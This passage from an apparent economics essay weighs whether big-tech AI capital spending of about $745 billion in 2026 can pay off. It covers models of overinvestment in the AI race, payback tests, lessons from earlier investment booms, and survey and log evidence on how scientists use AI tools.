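The row for a gradual effect is based on Scott and colleagues' comparison of their model with an older estimate, which valued 2.2 extra years at $7.1 trillion for Americans over 51. With the same age group, discount rate and value of life, their model gives $21 trillion. They attribute the remaining threefold difference to the older study's assumption that the improvement phases in. The rows for earlier arrival use a 2% discount rate, as Scott and colleagues do when they convert their totals into yearly sums.

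Those two rows deserve the most attention. AI's leaders mostly promise speed, and researchers were already working on ageing without AI. If the treatment would have come anyway, the spending only makes it arrive some years earlier.

Other considerations lower the required chance. The $37.6 trillion covers only Americans, and Scott, Ashwin and colleagues estimate in *International gains to achieving healthy longevity* that the yearly benefit of one more year of life is about 4% to 5% of GDP in a range of countries. The companies will also pay the $3 trillion over decades, with some of Meta's leases running for 30 years. That total includes spending unrelated to AI, such as Meta's consumer gadgets and Alphabet's and Amazon's payments for content. Most of the computing will serve programmers, office workers and people searching the web. If those uses justify nine-tenths of the bill, medicine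 has to justify only $300 billion, and the required chance falls from 8% to 0.8%.

For society, then, the bet can be reasonable at quite low odds, but it looks much worse for investors. At Nordhaus's 2%, they would collect $0.75 trillion from the extra year of life if it were certain to arrive, a quarter of what the companies have committed. At 6% they would collect $2.3 trillion, still less than the commitment. At 17% they would collect $6.4 trillion, and would need a 47% chance of success to break even.

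Waiting makes this worse, because investors want a return of far more than 2% a year. If the treatment arrives in 15 years, investors require 10% a year, and the companies spend the $3 trillion evenly over that period, the spending has a present value of $1.5 trillion and the 2% share has a present value of $0.18 trillion. Investors would then recover about an eighth of their money. This also assumes that whoever paid for the data centres gets the whole share, leaving none for the drug company that ran the trials.

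### Research or ordinary work

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, think most of AI's value will come from outside science. Output per hour worked in the United States grew by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022. They attribute about 0.2 points of that to private research and development, and about 0.4 points, or a fifth, to private and public research together. About half of the growth came from giving workers more and better equipment. Much of the rest came from better management, practice, and the spread of existing methods. Employers also spend about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, so software that can replace labour has a much larger market outside research.

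They also argue that research is hard to automate. They took 14 tasks that an occupational survey lists for medical scientists and judged that reasoning alone was enough for six, including writing papers, applying for grants and teaching. Only one of the five most important tasks was among the six. The other eight include handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and running electron microscopes. An AI that could do all 14, they argue, could already do most other jobs, so those jobs would be automated first. They acknowledge that their sorting of the tasks is guesswork. They also had an interest in the conclusion, because they soon afterwards helped to found Mechanize, a company that aims to automate ordinary work.

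They still think research matters, and say that software that automated only research would add at least a few percentage points to annual economic growth.

The best reply to them is that a cure for cancer would be worth far more to people than it would add to output per hour. National income doesn't include Murphy and Topel's $3.2 trillion a year of longer life, so a calculation based on productivity leaves out what Amodei and Hassabis promise. Some of that gain came from people smoking less, so we can't credit all of it to research, but a fifth is still too low a figure for what research gives society. It is a much better guide to what investors can expect, since they get so little of the rest.

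Other critics think researchers may be among the first workers to be automated. Companies will use expensive AI where it replaces highly paid people, such as AI researchers. Mistakes also matter less in research than in surgery, because one excellent idea can make up for many bad ones. And human limits slow science down, since people can hold only a few things in mind at once, tire after some hours, and take nearly thirty years to train. Barnett answered one objection by arguing that technological progress depends on more than formal research. It also needs buildings, tools and ordinary labour, and automating those would speed it up too.

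Events since 2025 support Erdil and Barnett on revenue. Anthropic's growth has come mostly from programming, and it has disclosed no significant revenue from science. The evidence on the order of events is mixed. AI took over a great deal of programming before it took over shop work, which is roughly what the critics expected, since programmers are well paid and do much of their work by reasoning. Programming is also a large part of modern research. Erdil and Barnett had pointed out that automated coding brought science only marginal benefits, but they were describing much weaker tools, so that observation is now weak evidence.

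Their list of 14 tasks has held up better. In Anthropic's enzyme project, Claude finished its part within a day, leaving researchers the slower work of finding out what the enzymes do. AI can probably now do some of the planning of studies, which the list did not count as pure reasoning, but a language model alone can't prepare tissue.

### The same money spent on research directly

Society could also pay scientists to look for cures. Tom's Hardware's *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* (2026), citing the Financial Times, puts the 2026 capital expenditure of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at $745 billion. Murphy and Topel put US federal spending on health research at about $28 billion in 2005, or about $47 billion in today's prices, and today's budget is still roughly that size. The United States spends roughly $5 billion a year on public farm research, and governments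 worldwide spend roughly $50 billion a year on energy research. Together these come to about a seventh of what the four companies are spending on buildings and equipment in 2026.

Small research budgets have produced valuable medicines. Ledley and colleagues traced $11.7 billion of funding from the National Institutes of Health, the main US public funder of medical research, behind the ten drugs that the government first selected for price negotiations. Because they started from ten successes, their total is a poor guide to the cost of research that came to nothing. In Britain, *The longevity dividend*, an article calling for more spending on the science of ageing, puts spending on such research at 0.049% of the yearly cost of ageing.

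If one year's $745 billion went into a fund earning 3%, it would pay out about $22 billion a year forever, enough to raise US federal spending on health research by nearly half. By Murphy and Topel's estimates, the extra research would be worth its cost if it permanently lowered deaths from cancer and heart disease by about 0.75%. They do not show that extra grants would achieve this. A sudden rise in funding might mostly raise the pay of existing scientists, and returns usually fall as easy projects run out.

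The comparison is also unfair to the companies because data centres, unlike grants, earn money. If customers pay back the $745 billion, the computing will have cost society little. If the companies had not spent the money, it would not have gone to the National Institutes of Health. Shareholders would have taken it as dividends or put it into other businesses, which have the same difficulty making money from cures as AI companies do. This difficulty is the main economic reason for governments to fund medical research.

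A government can fund both research and AI, since research money can buy AI. One per cent of the US health research budget would buy about 45,000 AI runs a year the size of Anthropic's enzyme project, at about $10,500 each. Laboratories would then have to test the results.

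## When heavy investment becomes overinvestment

Investors' losses alone do not prove overinvestment, which depends on the return to society. Economists have modelled when a technology race leads to overinvestment, and their results for AI conflict.

Most of the money comes from five American companies. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, collected their worldwide capital expenditure from company filings and forecasts, in billions of dollars:

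| Company | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 83 | 132 | 200 | 285 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 53 | 91 | 180 | 255 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 44 | 65 | 175 | 250 |
| Meta | 31 | 39 | 72 | 135 | 195 |
| Oracle | 5 | 7 | 21 | 65 | 105 |
| Total | 155 | 226 | 381 | 755 | 1,090 |
| Compared with US GDP | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 3.4% |

Plans for 2026 have grown since they published these figures in June. The first four companies had forecast a combined $690 billion, and Tom's Hardware now puts the total at $745 billion. No company has given guidance for 2027, so Wachter and Wachter estimated that column from contracts and leases. US telecommunications investment peaked at about 1.5% of GDP in the late 1990s, well below the 2026 share. Wang and Chen cite a Goldman Sachs model in which annual AI-related capital spending reaches about $1.6 trillion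 by 2031.

### How a race leads companies to spend too much

The simplest cause of overinvestment is a race for a market in which a few winners take most of the sales. Suppose four companies compete for a fixed $1.6 trillion in sales, and each company's share of sales equals its share of their combined spending on data centres. If each spends $100 billion, each earns $400 billion and keeps $300 billion. But a company that spends $200 billion while the others spend $100 billion gets two fifths of the market, earns $640 billion and keeps $440 billion. The others have the same incentive, so spending rises until each company spends $300 billion. Each still earns $400 billion but now keeps only $100 billion. Together the companies have spent an extra $800 billion, and customers have gained nothing from it.

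The example is extreme because the extra spending creates no new sales. In a real market, some of a company's extra sales are new and some come from rivals. The company earns the same from both, but sales taken from rivals benefit society only to the extent that customers get something better. The larger the share that comes from rivals, the more a company's reward for spending can exceed the benefit to society.

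AI companies take a great deal of business from one another. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can easily switch between companies' models. After its launch period, a leading model loses half its share of revenue within twelve weeks and 96% within a year. Newer models from rivals take about four fifths of what it loses. Zhang, Zhang and Xu estimate that a company that stopped releasing models would lose its market share at almost 90% a year. OpenRouter's customers switch unusually readily, and large firms with long contracts move more slowly. Even so, it is easy to see why Goswami (2026), in *The AI Investment Cycle*, calls heavy investment a strategic trap, in which spending heavily is each large company's best choice whatever the others do.

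An investment mistake is harder to recover from when equipment ages quickly, because the equipment may be obsolete before the customers arrive. A company that buys $100 of chips, expects to use them for five years and needs a 10% return must earn about $30 a year from them after running costs. If better chips make them uncompetitive after three years, it would have needed about $43 a year. Microsoft and Alphabet spread the cost of their servers over six years, and Meta over five and a half. Amazon shortened the period for some of its servers to five years in 2025, citing the pace of progress in AI. A company that expects fast ageing can buy less, so overinvestment comes from assuming the equipment will last longer than it does.

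More data centres make computing cheaper, and overinvestment is also more likely when lower prices bring in little extra demand. If the price halves and customers use twice as much, revenue holds steady and people get much more done. If they use only 10% more, revenue falls by 45%, and most of the new capacity just moves customers from one supplier to another. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the price of AI of a given quality falls by about 70% a year, so customers must use 3.3 times as much each year to keep revenue level. So far they have, as growth rates in the same study imply that OpenAI's revenue roughly tripled in a year and Anthropic's grew about four and a half times. But demand also rises for other reasons, such as people learning what AI can do, so we can't tell from these figures how customers would respond to lower prices alone.

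### Debt and circular deals

A company can avoid building too much by waiting to see how much customers want, but in a race, companies give up that chance because they hope to gain a head start. Shortages make this worse. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, warns in its *Annual Economic Report 2026* that scarce electricity, chips and grid equipment push companies into long contracts for future capacity that, like Anthropic's, still bind them if demand disappoints.

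Borrowing makes overinvestment riskier because lenders expect payment whether or not customers come. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, January 2026) found that planned investment would force companies to rely less on operating income and more on debt, including fast-growing loans from private funds. It considered the risk to financial stability moderate. *When it all comes crashing down* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025) reports that Meta sold $30 billion of bonds in October 2025 and raised another $30 billion through a joint venture that kept the debt off its balance sheet. By June 2026, the Bank for International Settlements had reported that the largest companies' commitments were growing faster than their earnings, and that lenders had begun to charge some AI firms more for risk.

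In a circular deal, a supplier invests in its own customer. Suppose a chip maker buys $10 billion of shares in an AI company, which spends the money on the chip maker's products. The chip maker reports $10 billion of sales. If the chips cost $4 billion to make, it has in effect paid $4 billion for $10 billion of shares. That is a bargain if the AI company succeeds, but if it fails, the chip maker loses both its investment and its customer. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists gives Nvidia's planned $100 billion investment in OpenAI as an example. Purchases of Anthropic shares by companies that sell it computing power have some of the same features.

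Such deals are not necessarily wasteful, since AI companies also have paying customers, but they make demand harder to judge from outside. Nvidia's data-centre sales, which Wang and Chen count among the evidence that the boom has real foundations, reached $75.2 billion in a single quarter. But these sales are other companies' capital expenditure, so they cannot show that anyone will pay enough to use the data centres. BIS adds that companies disclose the terms of these arrangements poorly, and that borrowers may have pledged the same asset to more than one lender.

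### A model in which the race wastes a third of the money

*The AI investment race* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026), a BIS working paper, combines these forces in one model. In the model, firms compete over time for a few dominant positions and fund their investment partly with debt and stakes in one another. Each firm counts the sales it expects to win but ignores the loss to its rivals, so together they invest more than the technology's benefit to society justifies.

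AI firms also invest before they know how productive AI will be. If it is less productive than they expected, firms in debt must sell their chips and data centres. This equipment is specialised, so the most likely buyers are other AI firms, which are in trouble at the same time. Prices then collapse and the losses spread. The more debt firms have, the larger the losses.

Rungcharoenkitkul based the model's quantities on company accounts and published deals. In his baseline, which he describes as conservative, firms invest about 1.5 times the efficient amount. If demand responds less to lower prices, they invest about three times that amount. At these ratios, about $250 billion to $500 billion of the $745 billion that four companies plan to invest in 2026 would be excessive. In the model, larger booms end in deeper busts, the rush to commit early makes a bust more likely, and only a strong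 gain in productivity can keep the boom going.

The annual report uses a contest model by the same economist and defines the industry's surplus as revenue minus capital expenditure and debt payments. In this model, the surplus shrinks as companies commit more money, and it can turn negative if AI's productivity is half what they expected and some of the financing disappears.

The 1.5 comes from a model and depends on the assumption that a few firms will take most of the market. The evidence for that is mixed. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, reports that the number of developers offering the best combinations of quality and price has risen from two to eight in three years, and that each usually stays in that group for only a few months. But the companies only have to believe that a few will win for the race to happen. If they are wrong, the overinvestment is probably worse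 for investors, because no one will earn the profits the companies were spending to win.

### A model in which companies invest too little

Zhang and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about investment in AI models. A company that improves its model takes profit from rivals, which encourages it to invest too much, but it earns nothing from the benefit users get beyond what they pay, which encourages it to invest too little. The researchers prove that, if rivals' investment plans stay the same, investment is excessive only when the profit taken from rivals exceeds the benefit that users keep.

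If each company also sets its prices to maximise its current profit, the comparison depends only on market shares:

profit taken from rivals ÷ benefit users keep = (1 − s₀ − s) / (1 − s)

Here s is the company's own share of use, and s₀ is the share of free models and smaller ones outside the main competition. Zhang and colleagues use a market with three main developers at 27% each and 19% for everything else. The ratio is 0.54 ÷ 0.73, or 0.74, so companies invest too little. When a user of a free model switches to a better, paid one, the user gains and no competitor loses profit. Without the free and smaller models, s₀ would be zero and the two effects would cancel out.

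The pricing assumption matters less than one might expect. Without it, the ratio ranges from 0.15 to 0.89 across profit margins of 40% to 80% and the study's estimates of how strongly buyers respond to price. Zhang and colleagues also tried a game in which companies choose when to release models in response to one another. Competing companies in that game release models less often than would be best for society, and a cartel would release them less often still. However, the game has a stable solution only at some release costs.

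The two models give different results partly because they cover different assets. An improved AI model can benefit every user, whereas a data centre can serve only so many people, and a second one adds little if it is half empty. Companies could therefore be investing too little in better AI models and too much in data centres to run them, although the two can't be separated completely because training also requires data centres.

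Zhang and colleagues leave out debt and busts, which are central to Rungcharoenkitkul's model. The surplus in the BIS annual report leaves out whatever customers gain beyond the price they pay. That gain could be large, since innovators usually keep little of the value of their inventions. The BIS model is the better guide for judging capital expenditure, because most of the money goes into chips and buildings. But nobody has observed the efficient level of investment, so the 1.5 cannot be checked directly.

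### Whether the spending can pay for itself

The payback test is cruder but easier to check. An investment pays for itself if:

yearly revenue ≥ I/L + running costs + r × I

I is the capital expenditure, L is the number of years the equipment lasts, and r is again the required yearly return, or cost of capital. For $745 billion of capital expenditure at a 10% cost of capital, revenue must reach about $220 billion a year before running costs if the equipment lasts five years, and about $320 billion if it lasts three. The table shows how other assumptions change those figures.

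| Assumption | Equipment lasts five years | Equipment lasts three years |
|---|---|---|
| Basic test | $224 billion | $323 billion |
| Companies repay in equal yearly instalments, like a mortgage | $197 billion | $300 billion |
| $150 billion of the spending is not for AI | $179 billion | $258 billion |
| 40% goes on buildings and power equipment that last 20 years | $179 billion | $238 billion |

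The instalments are lower because the basic test charges 10% on the full sum every year, even after the company has recovered part of it. The $150 billion is what the four companies spent in 2022, before the boom, on things such as warehouses, offices and ordinary cloud computing. The companies may spend more on these now. The 40% is only an illustration.

These figures all cover one year's purchases. If the four companies spent $745 billion every year on equipment that lasted five years, they would eventually be paying for five years' purchases at once. Replacing worn-out equipment would cost $745 billion a year, and a 10% return on the $2.2 trillion of equipment not yet written off would add about $220 billion, for a total of about $970 billion a year. If running costs took a third of revenue, the companies would need about $1.45 trillion of revenue a year. The Sun's *AI investment bubble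 inflated by trio of dilemmas* reports a larger estimate from the consultancy Bain, that the industry needs about $2 trillion of additional revenue by 2030.

Present revenue is well short of that, but not trivial. Anthropic's revenue is running at $81 billion a year, which would pay for about $47 billion of computing a year at its third-quarter ratio of revenue to computing costs. That is about a fifth of the $224 billion in the basic test, from a single customer, though some of the money goes to other suppliers and some covers running costs. The four companies also use AI in their own search, advertising and office software, where the extra revenue is hard to separate from what they would have earned anyway.

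The test is harsher for a single AI model. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a leading model that cost $0.1 billion to $1 billion to train must reach a revenue run-rate of roughly $0.3 billion to $3 billion within a month of launch to repay that cost. Developers can accept this because they build several versions from one trained base and use what they learn to build the next. That knowledge loses 40% to 50% of its value a year, while a particular version loses 96%.

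### What the spending reveals about expectations

Wachter and Wachter use companies' spending on AI to infer how much more productive the companies expect it to become. They point out that these companies risk bankruptcy unless profits grow to match their investment. If the companies are acting sensibly, they must expect AI to become much more productive.

In Wachter and Wachter's model, the best amount of equipment rises in proportion to productivity. The five companies are expected to spend seven times as much in 2027 as in 2022, but productivity needn't rise sevenfold to justify that. Suppose an industry has $100 billion of equipment and replaces $28 billion of it a year. To have $270 billion of equipment a year later, it must buy an extra $170 billion on top of the usual $28 billion, which is about seven times its normal spending. Wachter and Wachter calculate that the five companies'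 spending implies a rise in AI productivity by a factor of about 2.7.

That alone would add about five percentage points to US economic growth by 2030. Their scenarios reach as much as 58 points if further jumps of the same size follow, which they give a 50% chance in each of two years. By comparison, the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise productivity across the economy by about 0.7 points over ten years, based on the tasks it could do.

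The calculation measures what companies expect, and companies can be wrong. It also treats the whole AI industry as one investor, so it leaves out any race between companies. In the example of the four companies, each acts sensibly, but together they spend three times as much as they need to. If racing accounted for a third of the 2027 spending, as the BIS baseline would suggest, the equipment example would imply that productivity roughly doubles instead of rising by a factor of 2.7. This is still a large gain, so companies may expect a great deal from AI and also spend too much because they are afraid of losing the race.

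### The case that the boom must fail

Servaas Storm, an economist at Delft University of Technology, argues in *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on ‘Scaling’ AI* (2025) that the boom cannot succeed, and gives four reasons. Customers will not pay enough to justify more than $5 trillion of data centres by 2030, especially with Chinese competitors pushing prices down. Companies will borrow heavily to buy chips that may be obsolete in two or three years. Suppliers of transformers, turbines and grid connections cannot keep up, so data centres that now take about two years to build could take seven or more. And language models will stay unreliable however much computing power companies add, because the models only match patterns.

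Later evidence has weakened the last of these most. Zhang and colleagues find that the best models still improve each year by about one standard deviation of ability among the models on sale. Customers have also paid far more than Storm expected for what he called "rather modest services". His argument about building delays is in tension with his argument about revenue, because if companies cannot finish their data centres, computing will stay scarce and its price should hold up. Delays would still hurt companies that had already borrowed the money.

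His strongest point is about borrowing against short-lived chips, and it does not depend on pessimism about the technology. A company that takes on five-year debt to buy chips that last three years has to buy new chips while it is still paying for the old ones. Rapid progress in AI hardware makes that problem worse.

Storm excludes specialised tools from his forecast. He thinks that models for protein science and drug research will probably pay off, and that they need far less spending than general-purpose AI.

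Professional investors also had doubts. Storm cites a Bank of America survey from November 2025 in which more than half of the fund managers said that AI shares were already in a bubble. The share who thought companies were investing too much in data centres was 20 percentage points larger than the share who disagreed. The respondents managed around $500 billion, and many may have kept their AI shares anyway. The survey also predates most of Anthropic's growth, so it is weak evidence about the position a year later.

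### What earlier booms left behind

The BIS compares AI with the canal boom of the 1830s, Britain's railway mania of the 1840s, the enthusiasm for electrification in the 1920s and the internet boom of the 1990s. In each case, a real technological advance attracted more money than commercial returns could justify, and the reversal brought a recession. The technologies survived, but many investors lost their money.

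A network can be useful and still ruin its builders if it earns too little to repay the cost of construction. Suppose a company borrows $1 billion to lay a telephone cable, expecting to earn $100 million a year after running costs, but earns only $20 million. At a 10% return, the cable is worth $200 million, so its backers have lost $800 million. The cable is still worth running because it earns more than it costs to run. Someone can buy it from the bankrupt company for $200 million, charge low prices and earn a normal return. Much the same happened with optical fibre in the late 1990s, when telecoms companies laid far more than customers could then use. Global Crossing and WorldCom went bankrupt in 2002, but the cables remained, and later internet companies used them cheaply.

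*AI speculative boom three key questions* (Johnson and Novelli, 2025) separates booms that build something useful, such as the railways, from those that do not, such as the Dutch tulip mania of the 1630s. AI falls somewhere between the two. The Economist's *What if the AI investment boom faces a chill that shocks markets* notes that railway mania left Britain with usable track, while much of the AI spending could end up worthless. If 60% of the $745 billion ($447 billion) goes on chips and servers that last five years, they will be worth almost nothing by the early 2030s. The buildings and power equipment bought with the other $298 billion would still have about fifteen years of use.

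A crash would still make computing cheap for a while, as the telecoms crash made bandwidth cheap. Scientists could benefit, but they would have only a few years to use the chips, so a laboratory would need to have its questions, data and staff ready when prices fell.

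## How far general-purpose AI has reached scientific work

Cheaper computing will help science only if scientists have a use for it, and many already do. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed more than 600 scientists for Google and found that nearly half use some form of AI every day. That could mean running a specialised model that predicts how two molecules fit together, or asking a chatbot to shorten an abstract. Each way of counting users includes some of these activities and misses others.

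### How researchers count users

One way to measure AI's reach into science is to search published papers for the names of AI techniques. Bianchini, Geuna and Shermatov (2025), in *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing*, searched titles, abstracts and keywords for 203 terms such as "neural network" and counted roughly 40,000 AI papers in 2000 and more than 600,000 in 2024. Computer science accounts for 57% of AI papers, and together with engineering and mathematics it accounts for over three quarters. The count includes research on AI itself as well as research that applies AI to other subjects. It misses uses such as a chemist having ChatGPT fix a program, because researchers rarely mention them in an abstract.

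Another method is to look for traces of machine-written prose. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, compared 15 million biomedical abstracts from before and after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Some words, such as "delves", suddenly became much more common. If a word goes from appearing in 1% of abstracts to 4%, and nothing else explains the change, language models must have been used on at least 3% of abstracts. By combining many such words, they estimated that at least 13.5% of the abstracts from 2024 had been written or edited with a language model. Liang and colleagues also found traces across fields by September 2024, in up to 22% of computer science papers and at most 9% of mathematics papers.

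Those figures are two years old, and authors can delete the telltale words. Most journals allow AI if its use is declared, but few authors declare it, according to the ethicist Sebastian Porsdam Mann, quoted by 许 (2026) in *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*, a Chinese account of a report in Nature.

Company logs are more direct, since they record what people type. In January 2026 OpenAI counted almost 8.4 million ChatGPT messages a week on advanced science and mathematics, from about 1.3 million users, including students and engineers, who sent six or seven each. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) studied 1,819 academic scientists enrolled in an OpenAI plan for researchers. They sent 580,186 scientific messages in 34 days, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026). The study describes enthusiasts, since each sent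 about 66 messages a week, ten times as many as users in the wider group.

Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) covers 207,049 research sessions from August and September. They come only from consumer accounts, so a drug company using Claude under a business contract would not appear. A language model sorted the sessions by field and task. According to 박 (2026), *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서*, a Korean summary of the technical report, the model was tested on 5,000 invented conversations with known answers and got the field right 83% of the time and the task right 69% of the time. The results by field are therefore more reliable than those by task.

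Public computer code provides evidence of AI use from outside the companies. *How Do Scientists Use Claude Code?* estimates that 2.1% of scientists with identifiable profiles on the code-sharing site GitHub were using Anthropic's programming tool in February 2026, and that the share would reach about 10% by the end of the year if growth continued. Use ranged from about 1.4% in mathematics and environmental science to 3.4% among economists and social scientists. These figures cover only one product and only publicly posted work, so total use of AI coding tools must be higher.

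Surveys can reach people whose work leaves no such traces, but those who like AI are more willing to answer questions about it. The publisher Wiley found that 84% of the researchers it surveyed in 2025 had used AI, up from 57% a year earlier. An increase that large in one year may partly reflect a change in who replied.

The best source for companies is the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which questions a large sample of firms every two weeks. At the end of 2025, about 18% of firms reported using AI in any business function, a question the Bureau had just introduced. The older question, about AI in producing goods or services, gave about 10%, so wording alone can nearly double the result. In early 2024, the Bureau's economists found that use ranged from 1.4% in agriculture and construction to 18.1% in the information industry. The agriculture figure is little guide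 to farming, because the survey leaves out farms and counts businesses such as forestry and farm services. The survey also doesn't show whether hospitals and electricity companies that report using AI use it to treat patients and run the grid or to write letters.

In drug and medical-device firms, use of AI lags far behind expectations. According to Anthropic's *The Claude Science product guide* (2026), the consultancy Deloitte found that 78% of leaders in those industries expected AI to drive major change that year, but only 14% had fully built it into daily work. Anthropic cites these figures to sell a product.

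### Deep in writing and code, shallow in experiments

Anthropic's study is useful because it compares what scientists do with Claude with how they spend their research time. The figures in the table come from 박 and from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026). The sessions outside Claude Code are from Claude's ordinary chat and office versions.

| Research task | Share of research time | Share of Claude sessions | Share of Claude Code sessions |
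|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 27.6% | 33.7% | 48.1% |
| Writing and communication | 16.0% | 32.0% | 17.6% |
| Data gathering | 28.6% | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Ideas and hypotheses | 7.1% | 4.2% | 2.1% |

Writing makes up twice as large a share of scientists' use of Claude as of their working time. Drafting manuscripts is the most common task, at 18.6% of ordinary sessions. Data gathering's share of use is less than half its share of working time, because much of that work means growing cells, seeing patients or running instruments. Anthropic also had a language model rate how well AI could do each task. Scientists hardly use Claude for the lowest-rated fifth of tasks, which contains most of the physical work.

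The classification behind the study assigns 63.4% of scientists' working time to teaching, reviewing and other duties. Research takes up the remainder, and writing accounts for about 6% of total working time.

Use also varies by field. Computer scientists make up 4.3% of the world's researchers but account for 32.7% of Claude Code research sessions. Researchers in AI and machine learning make up 1.2% but account for 15.2%, nearly 13 times their share. A good part of what the companies call AI for science is therefore people using AI to build more AI. Chemistry and medicine, the fields closest to the promised cures, have fewer sessions than expected from their numbers of researchers. Medicine still ranks third overall, at 7.7% of ordinary Claude sessions, because it has so many researchers.

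Science is a small part of what people do with general-purpose AI. Scientific tasks made up about 7% of Claude use in September 2025, against 36% for programming, according to Anthropic's Economic Index, a regular study of all Claude use. In the June 2026 edition, computing and mathematical occupations still account for about 30% of use, though they make up 4% of US jobs.

Scientists' use of AI looks somewhat different in OpenAI's logs. Reading and learning make up 27.7% of the average scientist's scientific messages, and writing and communication 26.9%. Requests for the AI to carry out a whole piece of research on its own make up 0.4%. Axios' *OpenAI wants to be a scientific research partner* (2026) reported that, in an earlier study by the company, fewer scientists and engineers used ChatGPT for analysis and calculation than for any other category of task, whereas this is the largest use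 of Claude. The companies categorise tasks differently, and Claude Code probably attracts people who analyse data by writing programs. Neither company's logs represent science as a whole.

The two studies' largest apparent disagreement, about research ideas, can be explained by what they count. OpenAI reports that 68% of scientists used ChatGPT to develop research ideas, while ideas make up only 4.2% of Claude sessions. The first figure counts people and the second counts sessions. A biologist who has 100 conversations a month, four of them about what to study next, would be among the 68%, though only 4% of her sessions are about ideas. Both figures fit a pattern in which most scientists sometimes discuss ideas with AI and few do it often. EconoTimes adds that ideas may also come up in sessions that the classifier labelled as something else.

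Liao and colleagues found that scientists exploring a subject often ask the AI to propose what to investigate, but once they are working on a specific question, they usually bring the idea themselves and ask the AI to refine or judge it. They ask for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests, and more often when the task needs greater expertise. 许 reports that about 45% of the scientists OpenAI surveyed said having to check or correct the AI's answers limited their value. 许 also reports that nobody yet knows how many of the AI's ideas reach a final paper.

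In Anthropic's survey of 528 scientists, respondents ranked generating ideas first and gathering data second among the activities most important to their results. These are the two activities in the table for which they use Claude less than their time would suggest, and this is the gap that matters for the promise of cures. Ideas make up 8% of sessions in Claude Science, Anthropic's newer product for laboratory researchers, which is close to the share of research time spent on them. Mackenzie, who collected early verdicts on the product for The Scientist, found that researchers liked its features but thought its reasoning weak.

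### What AI does to scientists' output

Scientists say they get much more done with AI. Those in OpenAI's survey estimated that their work would take 1.9 times as long without it, and coding nearly three times as long. Codreanu and colleagues found that it saves scientists nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research.

Both figures can be right, although the second looks far smaller. If work that takes x hours with AI would take 1.9x hours without it, the saving is 0.9x hours. A saving of seven hours a week then means that scientists spend about eight hours a week on work that AI speeds up. In a 45-hour week, working nearly twice as fast for those eight hours means getting about 16% more done overall.

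Both figures depend on people judging their own speed, which they do badly. In a 2025 trial by Becker, Rush and colleagues, 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Afterwards they thought AI had saved them about 20% of their time, but the tasks had taken 19% longer with it. AI tools have improved a lot since then, so the 19% is a poor guide to the effect of today's tools. There is less reason to think programmers have become better at judging their own speed, which they misjudged by about 40 percentage points.

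In *Scientific production in the era of large language models*, Kusumegi and colleagues (2025) used traces in the text of papers to identify when researchers began writing with AI. These researchers then posted about a third more papers in physics, mathematics and computing, and over 50% more in biology and social science. The largest gains went to those less likely to be native English speakers, which suggests that AI removed a language barrier. Polished prose used to be a rough sign of careful work, but among AI-assisted papers it no longer was.

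*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) covers 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. A language model identified those that used AI, with a score of 0.875 against experts' labels, where 1 is perfect. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations, or about 1.6 times as many per paper. They also became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. But the range of topics studied shrank by about 5%, and papers building on the same work cited one another less.

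AI can increase the number of papers published while narrowing the range of topics studied. Suppose ten laboratories each study a different topic and publish one paper a year. One topic then gains a large dataset, on which AI works well, and four other laboratories switch to it. If AI doubles the output of the five laboratories now on that topic, the total rises from ten papers a year to fifteen, while the number of topics falls from ten to six. Whether this is a loss depends on the topics the laboratories left. Some may have been dead ends, but diseases with little data will also be studied less.

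AI alone may not account for the threefold difference, because the scientists who adopted it early may also have had more money, better students or a more fashionable subject. The data also cover several generations of AI, starting long before chatbots, so they mostly concern machine learning in general. Chatbots may even widen scientists' reading, since Kusumegi and colleagues found that authors who wrote with AI cited a more varied literature. Elisabeth Bik, a scientific-integrity consultant quoted by 许, fears that chatbots will instead narrow research ideas by suggesting the same popular subjects to everyone.

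Bianchini and colleagues asked whether AI use is associated with better papers as well as more of them. They compared papers that used AI, papers whose acknowledgements mention a supercomputer, papers with both and papers with neither. In biochemistry and genetics, 5% of the papers with both were among the most-cited 1% in their field, five times the share expected by chance. A typical paper with neither had about a 5% chance of introducing a new term that later papers reused. The chance was modestly higher for papers with one of the two, and 16% for papers with both.

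The researchers warn that their data cannot show cause, since leading institutions tend to get new tools first. Their measure of novelty may also favour AI, because people usually name the models they build, and a name that others use counts as a new term whether or not anybody has discovered anything. Only about 1% of AI papers also acknowledge a supercomputer. The result mostly reflects specialised models and large simulations, because people who use a chatbot rarely acknowledge a supercomputer for it.

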